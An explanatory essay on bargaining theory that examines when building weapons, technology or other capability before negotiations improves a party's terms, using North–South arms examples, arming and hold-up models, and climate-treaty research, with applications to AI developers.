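# Building capability before bargaining: when it gives leverage in later agreements, and what that means for AI developers

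## The question and the concepts it needs

Building capability before bargaining means investing in weapons, technology or some other asset ahead of an expected negotiation. For example, two rival states, North and South, might both expect to open talks in two years on limits for a new military technology. Each has to decide how much of it to build before then, without knowing what the limits will be. North's defence ministry may argue that a large stock will win better terms. Its treasury may reply that the money will be wasted if the treaty scraps the stock, and its diplomats may worry that South will build in response or refuse any treaty that freezes North's lead. Any of them could be right, depending on what North builds, what South can see of it and what either side can credibly promise. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice, and some argue for taking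 the lead before governments or rivals settle any rules on safety.

This kind of preparation is also common outside arms control. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) gives the examples of a union that saves up a strike fund in the year before wage talks and a firm that fills its warehouses to sit out a strike. Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before the government took on the mineworkers' union. Such reserves cost money to build and store, and Muthoo advises weighing that cost against the better deal they are likely to bring.

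### The order of moves

The parties move in a fixed order. Each first builds capability, then observes, or fails to observe, what the other has built. They bargain next, and afterwards each complies with the agreement or breaches it.

By the time talks open, the builder has spent its money and cannot get it back, so the bargaining depends only on what the capability can still do. In Slantchev's *Military Threats*, a book on how states use armed force to coerce without fighting, military moves are costly, change the distribution of power, and can reveal what the mover is capable of. They don't always reveal it, so observation needs its own step. South may count North's launchers by satellite without learning how well the guidance software works. North may prefer that, or it may want South to see everything.

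The final step affects decisions made long before it. North could sign a limit and then secretly exceed it three years later. South considers that possibility before it signs, and North, knowing this, has to consider it before it builds.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) similarly divides bargaining between AI agents into two stages, separated by the moment when each agent knows which bargaining procedure the other has committed to. Before that moment, an agent can commit to part of a procedure, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare, for example by developing new capabilities. Afterward, the agents state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail, and end up with either compatible demands or a deadlock. DiGiovanni assumes for simplicity that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has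 private information, but North and South cannot count on either assumption.

### Dividing what an agreement is worth

A party's *disagreement payoff* is what it gets if the talks fail. Suppose an unlimited race would leave North and South with $20 billion a year each. Under a treaty they would have $100 billion a year between them, because each would stop paying for weapons that only cancel out the other's. The *agreement surplus* is the total under the treaty minus the sum of the disagreement payoffs, or $100 billion − $40 billion = $60 billion a year.

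Any split that gives each side more than 20 is better for both than having no treaty, and the two sides bargain over which of these splits to choose. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that logic alone does not settle this. Within that range, each side would rather give way than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other.

The usual benchmark comes from the mathematician John Nash. Under the Nash bargaining solution, in its simplest form, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. North gets 20 + 30 = 50, and so does South. The general version covers cases in which the parties cannot trade payoffs one for one. It picks the feasible outcome that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible, which Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, write as

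maximise (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u is a side's payoff under the agreement and d its disagreement payoff. If North takes 50, the product is 30 × 30 = 900. If North takes 60 and leaves South 40, it is 40 × 20 = 800. No other division of the 100 reaches 900.

The equal split depends on the parties being alike. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which first proposed the solution, assumed two bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences. Later work reached the same split by modelling the haggling itself. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player picks a level of toughness, and more toughness always raises the risk that the talks break down. The player with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so eases off, which leaves an equal split as the only stable outcome. Rasmusen also finds that a player who is more averse to risk ends up with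 less, and Muthoo adds that an impatient party does worse. For example, a buyer who badly needs a house this week will pay more than one who can wait. Half the surplus is therefore a starting point for analysis, but a poor forecast wherever one side is in much more of a hurry than the other.

*Leverage* is the improvement in a party's terms that comes from its position. Suppose a race would hurt South's economy more than North's, so that South would get only 10 if the talks failed. The surplus is now 70, and North gets 20 + 35 = 55, up from 50. The extra 5 is leverage, which North gained without building anything.

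The formula needs the right disagreement payoff, which is easy to get wrong. In Muthoo's example, Aruna would sell her house for as little as £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they settle on £60,000. A fixed offer of £59,000 from a stranger doesn't change that price, because Aruna would never take it while Mohan is offering £60,000, and Mohan knows this. If the stranger offered £65,000, Mohan would have to match it. What Aruna enjoys during the bargaining, such as living in the house, does count in her favour, and so does whatever she would get if some outside event ended the talks. The disagreement payoff in the half-the-surplus rule should therefore be what North receives while there is no treaty, or after outside events have ended the talks. An option that North could take only by walking out for good matters only if it is better than the deal already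 on offer.

A *take-it-or-leave-it offer* is a single final proposal that the other side can only accept or refuse. If North can make one, South will accept a little more than 20, and North keeps almost 80. The side that makes the offer therefore gets almost the whole surplus. North's difficulty is making South believe that the offer is final.

### Commitment, private information and standing

A *commitment* is a step that binds a party's later choices in a way the other side can see and believe. Schelling's example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He gains little by saying he will go no higher, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes a legally enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than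 the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The trick fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet. It also fails if he has already bound himself to $19,000, because the two commitments are incompatible and there can be no sale. Or he may offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer. Schelling thought that contractual commitments like this often move the negotiation elsewhere without ending it. For North and South, commitment may matter more as a way to make promises believable, such as a promise to stay within the limits or not to use an advantage later to reopen the terms.

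*Private information* is something that one party knows and the other does not. In Muthoo's example, a seller knows whether her house is sound, but the buyer does not. He cannot rely on her word, because the owner of a bad house would also claim it was sound. He may then refuse to pay what a sound house is worth, and a sale that would have suited both falls through. North is in the seller's position if it has a working prototype and South has reason to suspect a bluff.

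*Standing* means that a party is inside the negotiation and its consent counts. It includes the share of votes, quotas or exemptions that goes with the place. If a third state, East, owns no factory for the technology, North and South can sign an agreement without it and tell East afterwards. If East owns a large factory, limits that leave it out achieve little, so North and South have a reason to offer it a seat. Standing differs from leverage because East might win its seat and still get poor terms.

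### What a capability can change

So far "capability" has covered anything that a party builds up before the talks and that changes what it can do with or without an agreement. A capability can help its builder in three quite different ways, and the Nash formula shows where each one enters. Let G be everything that the treaty produces, and let c be what it costs a side to comply, for instance by giving up a useful weapon or by admitting inspectors. With G = 120 and compliance costs of 10 on each side, the total to share is 100 again. North's payoff is then

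d_N + ½ (G − c_N − c_S − d_N − d_S).

- A capability can raise North's disagreement payoff, d_N. A missile shield that would protect North in an unlimited race does this.
- It can lower North's cost of complying, c_N. If North has developed ordinary forces that do the same job as the weapon under discussion, a ban takes less away from it. Inspection equipment that can confirm a count without exposing a design has the same effect.
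- It can enlarge what there is to share, G. An example is a civilian use of the technology from which both states would profit, but only once a treaty allows them to trade in it.

Raising d_N by one unit shrinks the surplus, while lowering c_N or raising G by one unit enlarges it. Whether North should build first therefore depends on which of these quantities the new capability would change, and it would be a mistake to ask whether "strength" in general helps.

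A single capability can have more than one of these effects. Muthoo describes schemes in poor countries that give married women paid work. The wages add to what husband and wife have to share, and they also strengthen the wife's bargaining position by improving what she could expect after a divorce. An AI model could plausibly have all three effects. It could earn money for its developer without any agreement, make it easier for the developer to show that it is complying with an agreement, and produce research that both parties would share under one. The relative size of these effects can differ from model to model, and the parties may well disagree about it.

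### With whom AI developers bargain

AI developers may bargain in three relationships, and failure means something different in each.

Developers can bargain with each other, for example over how fast to release new models or which safety tests to run first. If they fail to agree, they go on competing. Neither company can compel the other, so an agreement would rest on contracts, reputation or each company's ability to check what the other does. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can agree to.

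A developer can also bargain with its own government over licences, testing rules or official access to its models. Because the government can legislate, the developer may face a law it did not help write if these talks fail, or it may face no law at all. Its disagreement payoff depends heavily on which of these it expects. The government may want to use the developer's most capable model and may also fear that model.

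Finally, a developer can have a stake in talks between its government and other states, though it may have no seat in them. Other states may count its models as part of its country's strength, but the government does the negotiating. Schelling observed that using an agent affects commitment in at least two ways. The agent may have instructions that it cannot easily change, as when a legislature has fixed by law what the executive may concede. The agent may also have its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases. Because a government has its own incentives too, it may hold out more firmly than the developer could, but it may also trade away the developer's lead for a concession on an unrelated issue.

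### From Schelling and Nash to models of arming

Schelling's essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and much later thinking about bargaining between hostile states builds on that book. He argued that bargaining power depends on the power to bind oneself. People commonly used the phrase as if the advantage went to whoever had more money, military force or ability to withstand losses, but Schelling held that these qualities are often no help and sometimes do harm.

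The book also changed how theorists set up such problems. Myerson (2009) writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that most game theorists of the 1950s used models that recorded only what each group of players could secure by cooperating, and left out who moves when and who knows what. Schelling's examples repeatedly depended on these details, and Myerson credits them with pushing John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who later built much of the modern theory, towards models that could include them. Modelling a sequence of moves such as build, observe, bargain and comply follows that tradition.

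Nash's 1950 solution took the disagreement payoffs as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the players determine them, in a game that Abreu and Pearce summarise in two stages. First, each player independently picks a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no deal, and the two threats together fix both disagreement payoffs. The players then receive whatever the Nash solution gives them from that starting point, so each picks its threat with the final division in mind. Because the solution always divides everything there is to share, a better threat raises one player's payoff only by lowering the other's. A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would hurt the player who made it, as long as it would hurt the other enough.

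Nash assumed that the parties could enforce whatever they agreed, so breach does not arise in his model. He also needed them to carry out their threats if they reached no deal, which Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, regard as a real difficulty in a game played only once. Choosing a threat costs nothing in Nash's game, whereas a missile force or a data centre takes years and a great deal of money to build, and it remains after the talks end, whether or not they succeed. *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict* and Robert Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996) belong to a later literature on bargaining between parties that could fight. Models of arming add a costly building stage before the bargaining, so each side pays for its disagreement payoff before it knows what terms it will get.

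## How capability changes the terms when everything is known

Suppose that North and South can count each other's weapons exactly, know what each weapon can do, and will keep any treaty they sign. Both sides still have a reason to build, and this simple case shows how strong that reason is. In practice, hidden building and broken promises add further problems.

### A baseline with numbers

Let the treaty be worth 1 in total. If the talks fail, a race or a war destroys part of this and leaves only D, which the two sides divide according to their relative capability. If North has a stock of a and South a stock of b, North's part of D is

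p = a / (a + b).

North's disagreement payoff is then pD, and South's is (1 − p)D. The two add up to D, so the agreement surplus is 1 − D, and the Nash bargaining solution gives North

pD + (1 − D)/2.

Each unit of capability costs its builder 1, paid before the talks.

If D = 0.8, North gets 0.8p + 0.1, where p is its part of D. When both sides hold 0.05 in weapons, p is ½, and each side gets 0.5 from the treaty and nets 0.45 after paying for its weapons. If North alone raises its stock to 0.15, p rises to 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, its share of the treaty rises to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and it nets 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. North has spent another 0.10 and is 0.10 better off, although neither side has used a weapon. The gain came out of South's share, which fell from 0.5 to 0.3.

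Half of North's extra 0.20 comes from its own prospects without a treaty rising from 0.4 to 0.6, and half comes from South's falling from 0.4 to 0.2. A missile shield that improved North's prospects by the same amount without worsening South's would raise North's share by only 0.10.

South can reason in the same way. Against a northern stock of 0.15, its best reply is to build up to about 0.2. This raises South's net payoff from 0.25 to about 0.36 and cuts North's to about 0.30, well below the 0.45 North started with. North then gains a little by going to 0.2 as well, and the buildup stops there.

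The stopping point follows from what one more unit is worth. North chooses a to make

Da/(a + b) + (1 − D)/2 − a

as large as possible. A small addition to its stock raises the first term at the rate Db/(a + b)² and costs 1 per unit, so North keeps building until the two are equal. South does the same. Because the sides are alike, they end with equal stocks, and putting b = a into the condition gives D/(4a) = 1, or a = D/4. With D = 0.8 each side builds 0.2.

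At that point p is ½ again and the treaty divides evenly, as it did when both held 0.05. Each side nets only 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30, and together they have spent 0.4 on weapons that cancel out. But neither side would do better by holding back alone. If North built only 0.05 against South's 0.2, its share would drop to 0.26 and it would net 0.21. Building therefore gets North better terms if South stands still, but the spending is wasted when both build.

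### What the gain depends on

The size of D matters a great deal. The table repeats the calculation for smaller values.

| What is left if talks fail (D) | North's gain from going alone from 0.05 to 0.15 | Stock each side builds when both respond | Each side's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | −0.075 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |

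Capability matters here only because it determines how the two sides divide what is left if negotiations fail. When failure would leave almost nothing, as a catastrophe shared by both sides might, even a large lead gains a side almost nothing. At the other extreme (D = 1), failure would destroy nothing, so a treaty saves nothing, and each side builds the most capability, 0.25.

The final split is even because the two sides have equal costs. If North can build at half South's cost, it ends up with twice South's stock, about 0.36 to 0.18, and each side spends about 0.18. North gets 0.63 of the treaty and nets 0.46, while South nets 0.19. North gains lasting leverage because matching its stock would cost South more than it would be worth. But North would still have done better if neither side had built anything and they had split the treaty evenly, for 0.5 each.

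Merely going first brings no such advantage. Suppose North builds, South sees North's stock and has time to respond, and the talks open only after that. South's best reply leaves North with √(Da) + (1 − D)/2 − a, which is again largest at a = D/4, and South also builds D/4. North could build so much that South gives up, but with D = 0.8 it would need a stock of 0.8 and would end up with a net payoff of 0.1. A head start gives North the 0.55 from the example only if the talks begin before South can catch up.

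It also matters how sharply the odds respond to a difference in stocks. Economists often write p as aᵐ/(aᵐ + bᵐ), where a larger m means that a given lead counts for more. The baseline has m = 1. With a general m each side builds mD/4, so at m = ½ the build-up in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.1. (For very large values of m the two sides no longer settle on a steady pair of stocks.)

Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in their survey *Economics of Conflict* (2007), derive the same division of the agreement from a slightly different economy. Each side splits its resources between guns and production, and everything they produce goes into a common pool. If they fight, part of the pool is destroyed and the winner takes the rest. The fraction that survives corresponds to D. In this economy, guns shrink the shared pool, so the amounts differ from D/4, but the pattern is the same.

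With m = 1 and equal resources, each side puts half of what it has into guns if it expects to fight. If it expects a settlement that splits the surplus, it puts in 44 percent when a war would leave 80 percent of the pool, and 17 percent when a war would leave only 20 percent. The prospect of such a settlement therefore reduces arming, and reduces it more when war would destroy more. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas also consider a settlement that divides the pool according to each side's chance of winning. Both sides then arm just as heavily as they would for a war, so the settlement saves only what the war would have destroyed.

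### Options that require walking out

The baseline formula includes pD in full, which is appropriate for ships that protect North's trade every day the talks continue. But North cannot seize a disputed province and also keep negotiating over it, so an army that can seize the province gives North an *outside option*, like the stranger's fixed offer for the house in Muthoo's example. Under the *outside-option principle*, this option affects the terms only if it is worth more than the share North would get without it.

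Suppose that two equally patient sides would divide a total of 1 evenly, and that North can secure 0.1 by walking out. If North raises that payoff to 0.4, its share of the agreement stays at 0.5. If North raises it to 0.6, South has to match it, and North gets exactly 0.6. If we instead used the same three payoffs as North's disagreement payoffs in the Nash formula, with zero for South, North's predicted shares would be 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80.

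The difference is large enough to reverse the advice to North. In the earlier example, D = 0.8 and both sides hold 0.05. If D is instead what they would fight over after leaving the talks for good, North could expect 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 from leaving with a stock of 0.15. South therefore offers 0.6, and North nets 0.45, the same as before it built. In the baseline, the extra weapons brought a net gain of 0.10. If both sides had started from 0.10, no increase would make North better off.

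Binmore, Shaked and Sutton compared the two ways of predicting a deal in *An outside option experiment* (1989). They objected that economists had often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs without asking whether anyone would really use them. They instead worked out the best strategies in a model of the bargaining itself, which led them to the outside-option principle. In their experiment, the principle's prediction did well against the conventional one.

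A later study by Kahn and Murnighan (1993), *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the players' outside options along with their cost of delay, the chance that the game would end, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference. The principle therefore seems a reasonable guide to whether a capability will matter, but the experiments give little reason to trust the exact shares it predicts.

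### Rules that reward arms less

Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two settlements differ only in the rule for dividing the pool, and that alone changes how much the sides arm. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos studied this effect more systematically in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (2002) by comparing three division rules.

- *Split-the-surplus* gives each side its disagreement payoff plus an equal gain.
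- *Equal sacrifice* starts from each side's ideal payoff, which is the most it could get if the other side received only as much as it expects from a conflict. Both sides then give up the same amount from their ideal.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* lies between these and uses both the disagreement payoffs and the ideal payoffs.

In the baseline, all three rules produce the same split. When North holds 0.15 and South 0.05, North's ideal is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and South's is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. These add up to 1.2, so each side has to give up 0.1, leaving 0.7 and 0.3, the same as under Nash bargaining. The rules coincide because each side receives in full whatever the other gives up.

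Anbarci and colleagues break this equivalence by having the two sides contest land. Each side also has a fixed amount of human capital, which it can turn into guns or use as labour on its land. Land has diminishing returns, so an extra field is worth less to a side that already has many. Both sides first choose how many guns to make, then divide the land by a rule they have already settled on.

When the two sides are identical, each gets half the contested land under every rule. They arm most under split-the-surplus, less under Kalai–Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. Because guns use up labour, their final payoffs are highest under equal sacrifice and lowest under split-the-surplus. When a rule starts from what each side would get in a conflict, a gun directly raises its owner's claim. Under equal sacrifice, a gun matters only by changing the ideal payoffs, which are what each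 side would get in its best case. An extra gun slightly increases the land its owner could get in that case, but the owner would already have most of the land and would gain little from more.

Anbarci and colleagues take this as an argument for norms against threats. Condemning threats can let both sides arm less if it helps preserve a way of settling disputes that gives little weight to them, even though a diplomat may look hypocritical for doing so while her own government arms. The ranking holds when the sides are similar enough, but in numerical work with very unequal sides, no single rule was best for everyone. The model also assumes that both sides will follow the chosen rule after they have armed. A side that has gained a large military advantage might well prefer a different rule, and the model includes nothing that would hold it to the old one.

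The formal comparison omits Nash bargaining because it was hard to handle mathematically. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) includes it in a model of two countries that contest a resource and can trade with each other only if they settle peacefully. When the countries are equally armed, an extra gun shifts the division most under split-the-surplus, less under Nash bargaining and least under equal sacrifice.

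Large gains from trade also lower the return on weapons. When the gains are large enough, each country would rather own half the resource and trade than own all of it and have nobody to trade with. Its ideal deal then no longer depends on how it would fare in a war, and under equal sacrifice neither side arms. Under Nash bargaining, the usual rule, both sides always arm, though less than they would for a war.

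### When a settlement may not be available

In the models so far, both sides know they will reach a deal. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009), they can fight instead. Two countries choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choice, and then decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, they choose arms again in the next period. The basic model has no bargaining, so neither country can commit to leaving the other alone.

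If war costs enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither country arms and peace lasts forever. If war costs little enough, they may fight at once, because a war now spares them the cost of arming later. At costs in between, war in any period is possible but not certain. In one example, the winner of a war gains half of the loser's future income, the loser is left with nothing, and each country values the next period half as much as the current one. The in-between costs then run from one eighth to one half of a country's income per period.

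In this range, no single level of arms is stable, so countries end up at different levels. If both countries were heavily armed and at peace, either could save money by trimming its forces slightly, since attacking it would still not be worth the cost. But if both were lightly armed, either could gain by arming heavily and attacking. Jackson and Morelli describe doves, which have few arms, never attack and are sometimes attacked, and hawks, which have many arms, sometimes attack and never have to fear an attack. Some countries must also have a deterrent, a middling force that would be a poor choice against weaker opponents but keeps some hawks from attacking. Without deterrents, hawks would do too well and no country would choose to be a dove.

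The timing of arms decisions affects whether peace lasts. In an earlier model by Robert Powell, countries took turns adjusting their forces, so each could respond to the other's last move before the other moved again. That model led to a stalemate and lasting peace. Jackson and Morelli find that when both countries choose at the same time and war is not overwhelmingly costly, perpetual peace is possible only in special cases.

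The 2007 working paper of the same title adds settlements. After arming, the two countries may get the chance to sign a binding agreement, in which a dove pays a hawk just enough to prevent an attack. When they arm, they know only how likely this chance is. With three possible levels of arms, Jackson and Morelli (2007) find that as the chance of a settlement rises from a low starting point, war becomes less frequent overall. But more countries choose to be hawks and fewer choose a deterrent, so war becomes more likely when no settlement is available.

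This is because settlements mainly help doves, who can now buy their way out of a war. If nothing else changed, everyone would want to be a dove. The balance returns only when doves meet hawks more often. The extra spending on arms uses up what the countries save by fighting less, so their expected welfare does not change. Once settlements become likely enough, deterrents disappear, because a dove can count on paying off any hawk it meets.

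This result is harsher than Garfinkel and Skaperdas's, in which expecting to split the surplus reduced arming. The results differ largely because the surplus is divided differently. Jackson and Morelli's dove pays the hawk only enough to prevent a fight, so the weaker side keeps the whole saving from peace. Jackson and Morelli say that larger payments would give similar results. They also report that international data from 1816 to 2000 match their prediction of more peace and more widely differing levels of arms. But so many other things changed over that period that the match is weak evidence for their explanation.

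### Weapons that last

In Jackson and Morelli's model each country buys its forces anew every period, as it might hire soldiers by the year. Missiles and factories last longer. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, a draft paper, lets arms accumulate. Two states decide in each period whether to build one more unit, see what the other has done, and decide whether to attack. In the simplest version an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many weapons as the defender. (This m differs from the exponent above, since here a larger m favours the defender.)

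If the two states care enough about the future and about each other's territory, they build in step until neither could win by adding one unit while the other stood still, then stop building and keep the peace. If each state has a units and an attacker needs m times the defender's stock to win, this requires a + 1 < ma. When an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, one unit each is enough. At two to one they need two units each, at 1.5 to one three, and at 1.1 to one eleven. The unit stands for whatever a state can build before its rival sees it and responds, so poor monitoring also makes the race longer.

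These states do not bargain, so their weapons can protect them from attack but cannot win them better terms. A small lead is also hard to keep. Suppose an attacker needs a 1.5-to-one advantage and North has five units to South's four. One more unit would let North attack successfully, unless South built one too. If South expects North to build, it will build as well, and North will gain nothing from its extra unit. But if South expects North not to build, it has no need to build either, and North again has a reason to do so. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable, which creates some risk of war because North may build when South does not. When building is cheap or the states are very patient, South almost certainly builds and North almost certainly does not, so their stocks become equal or nearly equal again.

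In a second version, more weapons raise the chance of victory gradually. The two states again build up to the first stable level, unless building that much would cost so much that each prefers to fight at even odds in the first period. Fearon also considers states that differ in their aims or in how fast they can build. If one wants only security and the other wants territory, the one seeking security tends to arm more, because the state seeking territory has little use for a large force that it cannot use to gain anything. If one state can build faster, it ends up with more weapons or better ones. In these unequal cases a race can end in war, though Fearon's results suggest this is not very likely.

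The baseline can be extended to cover repeated bargaining with weapons that last. Suppose North and South divide a new treaty worth 1 every year for five years, with D = 0.8, and the weapons they build beforehand last throughout. Each unit of weapons now counts in five rounds of talks, so each side builds five times as much, or 1.0. The waste per round is still 0.2 for each side.

North's gain from a lead then depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose both begin with 0.05 and North goes to 0.15. North gives up 0.10 once, and its share is 0.20 higher in every round until South catches up. Over the whole five years, North comes out 0.10 ahead if South catches up after one round and 0.50 ahead if South needs three. If South catches up before the talks open, North loses the 0.10.

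## When preparation weakens the party that prepares

North got better terms partly because its weapons left South worse off without a treaty. But some kinds of preparation leave South better off without a treaty, and North can then end up with less than if it had not prepared.

Suppose a factory in North pollutes a river that both states use. Closing it would be worth 1 to South and 0.3 to North, but would cost North 0.6. North won't close it without payment, because it would lose 0.3. Together the two states would gain 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7, so South has a reason to pay. If they split the surplus evenly, South pays 0.65 and each state nets 0.35.

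Now suppose that North has already built a cleaner plant, so that closing the old one costs only 0.2. North gains 0.1 by closing it even if South pays nothing. South can see this, so it pays nothing and keeps its full gain of 1. The preparation raised the two states' total gain from 0.7 to 1.1 but cut North's gain from 0.35 to 0.1, before subtracting what North spent on the new plant.

Lowering the cost of complying normally helps the party that does it, but here it helps North only up to a point. If North gets the cost down to 0.4, it still won't act alone, the surplus is 0.9, and North nets 0.45. At a cost of 0.31, it nets almost 0.5. But once the cost falls below 0.3, North would close the factory anyway, so it would no longer be paid to do so. Even at zero cost, North would net only 0.3, less than it would have had without preparing.

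North could threaten to keep the factory open unless South pays, but South has little reason to believe the threat because keeping it open would leave North 0.1 worse off. An AI developer could be in the same position if its safety research reduced the burden of a precaution so much that the developer would take it whatever its rivals did.

### Hold-up

A party can also lose by preparing when its preparation is worthless without a deal, a problem economists call *hold-up*. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of a supplier that can adapt a piece of equipment to one customer's needs.

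1. The supplier spends $8,000 on the adaptation. This raises the equipment's value to the customer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else has any use for it.
2. The two then bargain over the price. The supplier cannot get its $8,000 back, so it is better off accepting any positive price than losing the sale.
3. The customer offers $1,000. The supplier accepts and ends up $7,000 out of pocket.
4. A supplier that foresees this doesn't adapt the equipment, and the two lose a net gain of $12,000 − $8,000 = $4,000.

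The customer in this example can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but the problem remains even if the customer and supplier split the value evenly. The supplier would then get $5,000 for the plain equipment and $11,000 for the adapted version. After paying for the adaptation it would keep only $3,000 of that $11,000, so it would do better not to adapt. It pays the whole cost of the adaptation but gets only half of the $12,000 of added value, and it would need more than two thirds to gain by adapting.

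A contract that paid extra for adapted equipment would solve this, but neither side can enforce one if no court can check whether the supplier did the work. A contract that leaves out something important for this reason is called *incomplete*. The owner of an asset decides whatever such a contract leaves open about its use, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) analysed how ownership therefore affects investment. Hart and John Moore (1988) studied contracts that the parties can renegotiate after investing.

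In the river example, North got worse terms because it had prepared. The supplier, by contrast, gets a better price, but the improvement doesn't cover what it spent.

Hold-up does less damage when the investment is also useful elsewhere. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which developers build AI agents on a platform that can raise its fees once they have invested. If developers can take their agents' settings and performance records to a rival platform, the first platform has to let them keep at least what they could earn on the rival, so they invest more. This works only if the rival trusts the records, which may be out of date or false.

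### Choosing worse technology before climate talks

Countries build power plants years before they agree on emissions, and economists have modeled how upcoming climate talks affect such choices. An early model appears in *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology* (1992), which Buchholz and Konrad published as a journal article in 1994. In their model, each country picks a technology that determines its cost of cutting a unit of emissions. The countries then decide how much to cut, either separately or in negotiations.

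Buchholz and Konrad find that a country may pick a technology that makes cutting emissions more expensive, even when one that makes it cheaper is available at no extra cost. Other countries see that it won't cut much and cut more themselves if there are no negotiations, and if there are, the country starts from a better disagreement payoff. In the river example, North would likewise keep the old plant if it could have either for free, because it would net 0.35 instead of 0.1.

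This depends on North's choice being hard to reverse. If North could switch to the cleaner plant the day after the talks failed, South would expect it to switch and have no reason to pay.

### What countries do while an agreement is delayed

The 2009 Copenhagen conference left binding limits on emissions to later talks. Beccherle and Tirole (2011), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, ask how such a delay affects policy in the meantime. In their model, two regions each choose a policy today, such as a pollution standard or an investment in clean equipment, and later negotiate emissions and a side payment. The main assumption is that a lax policy now makes it more expensive to cut emissions later, as when an electricity company builds coal-fired plants that will run for decades.

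A region with lax policies would pollute more if the talks failed, which lowers the other region's disagreement payoff and makes it willing to give up more for a deal. Beccherle and Tirole call this *brinkmanship*. The effect is strongest when the lax region has a lot of bargaining power and the other suffers badly from pollution.

A region with little bargaining power has a different reason to be lax. It expects to get little more than its disagreement payoff, so it plans as if the talks will fail. Without a deal it would cut emissions less, so clean equipment is less useful to it. It has a further reason if each extra tonne of pollution does more harm than the last. Committing itself to heavy pollution then increases the harm its neighbour suffers from each extra tonne, so the neighbour would cut its own emissions further if there were no deal.

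Suppose that each tonne of emissions does damage of 1 in each region. Under an immediate agreement, both regions would invest in clean equipment until preventing one more tonne cost 2. If they never expected an agreement, each would stop at a cost of 1, because it would ignore the damage to the other. In the simplest version of Beccherle and Tirole's model, a region that expects talks later also stops at 1. If the regions have equal bargaining power, brinkmanship and planning for failure each account for half of the shortfall from 2 to 1.

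Beccherle and Tirole find that delaying an agreement always leads to laxer policies than signing one immediately, and to more pollution even after the regions have signed. Compared with no talks at all, delayed talks can either reduce or increase pollution. In the simplest version of their model, they reduce it, because early investment is the same with or without later talks and the eventual agreement still lowers pollution. In other cases, brinkmanship is so strong that delayed talks lead to more pollution than no talks.

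Beccherle and Tirole apply this to governments that sell permits for future emissions. Each permit sold today commits the region to higher emissions later, since the government will then issue more permits in total. A region with no bargaining power gains from these sales. Buyers expect a treaty to make permits scarce, so they pay the high price that would follow a treaty, while the sale reduces what the region would have without a treaty by only the lower, no-treaty price. Beccherle and Tirole note that the price of European Union permits fell by 9 percent right after the Copenhagen summit, which fits the idea that traders had expected a treaty to raise it. They recommend that countries unable to agree on an ambitious treaty at least agree to limit such advance sales.

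### Short and long agreements

*Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012) and *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad, 2016) model countries that repeatedly invest in green technology and then decide how much to emit. Both papers assume that renewable energy replaces fossil fuel unit for unit. They also assume that a treaty can limit emissions but not dictate investment, partly because outsiders cannot easily check a country's research and development.

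Under a short agreement, the countries negotiate only after they have invested. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows that the bargaining then gives every country the same energy consumption, regardless of what it has built. If each is to consume 10 units, a country with 6 units of wind power gets an emissions quota of 4, and a neighbour with 2 units gets 8. The country with more wind power paid for all its turbines but shares the benefit with everyone else.

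Countries that expect a climate treaty may invest less in technology before talks than they would if they expected no treaty, because they expect the treaty to reduce total emissions and so have less reason to limit climate damage through their own investment. Every country can end up worse off than with no agreement, and this is more likely when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. Weak patent protection makes the problem worse, because others can copy what a country develops. The countries might do better to rule out short agreements in advance, but once they have invested, they would all gain from negotiating.

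A long agreement sets the quotas before the countries invest. A country with a fixed quota of 4 can use all the energy from any turbine it adds, so it has reason to build. Investment falls only near the end of the agreement, when the surviving turbines will count against their owner in the next talks.

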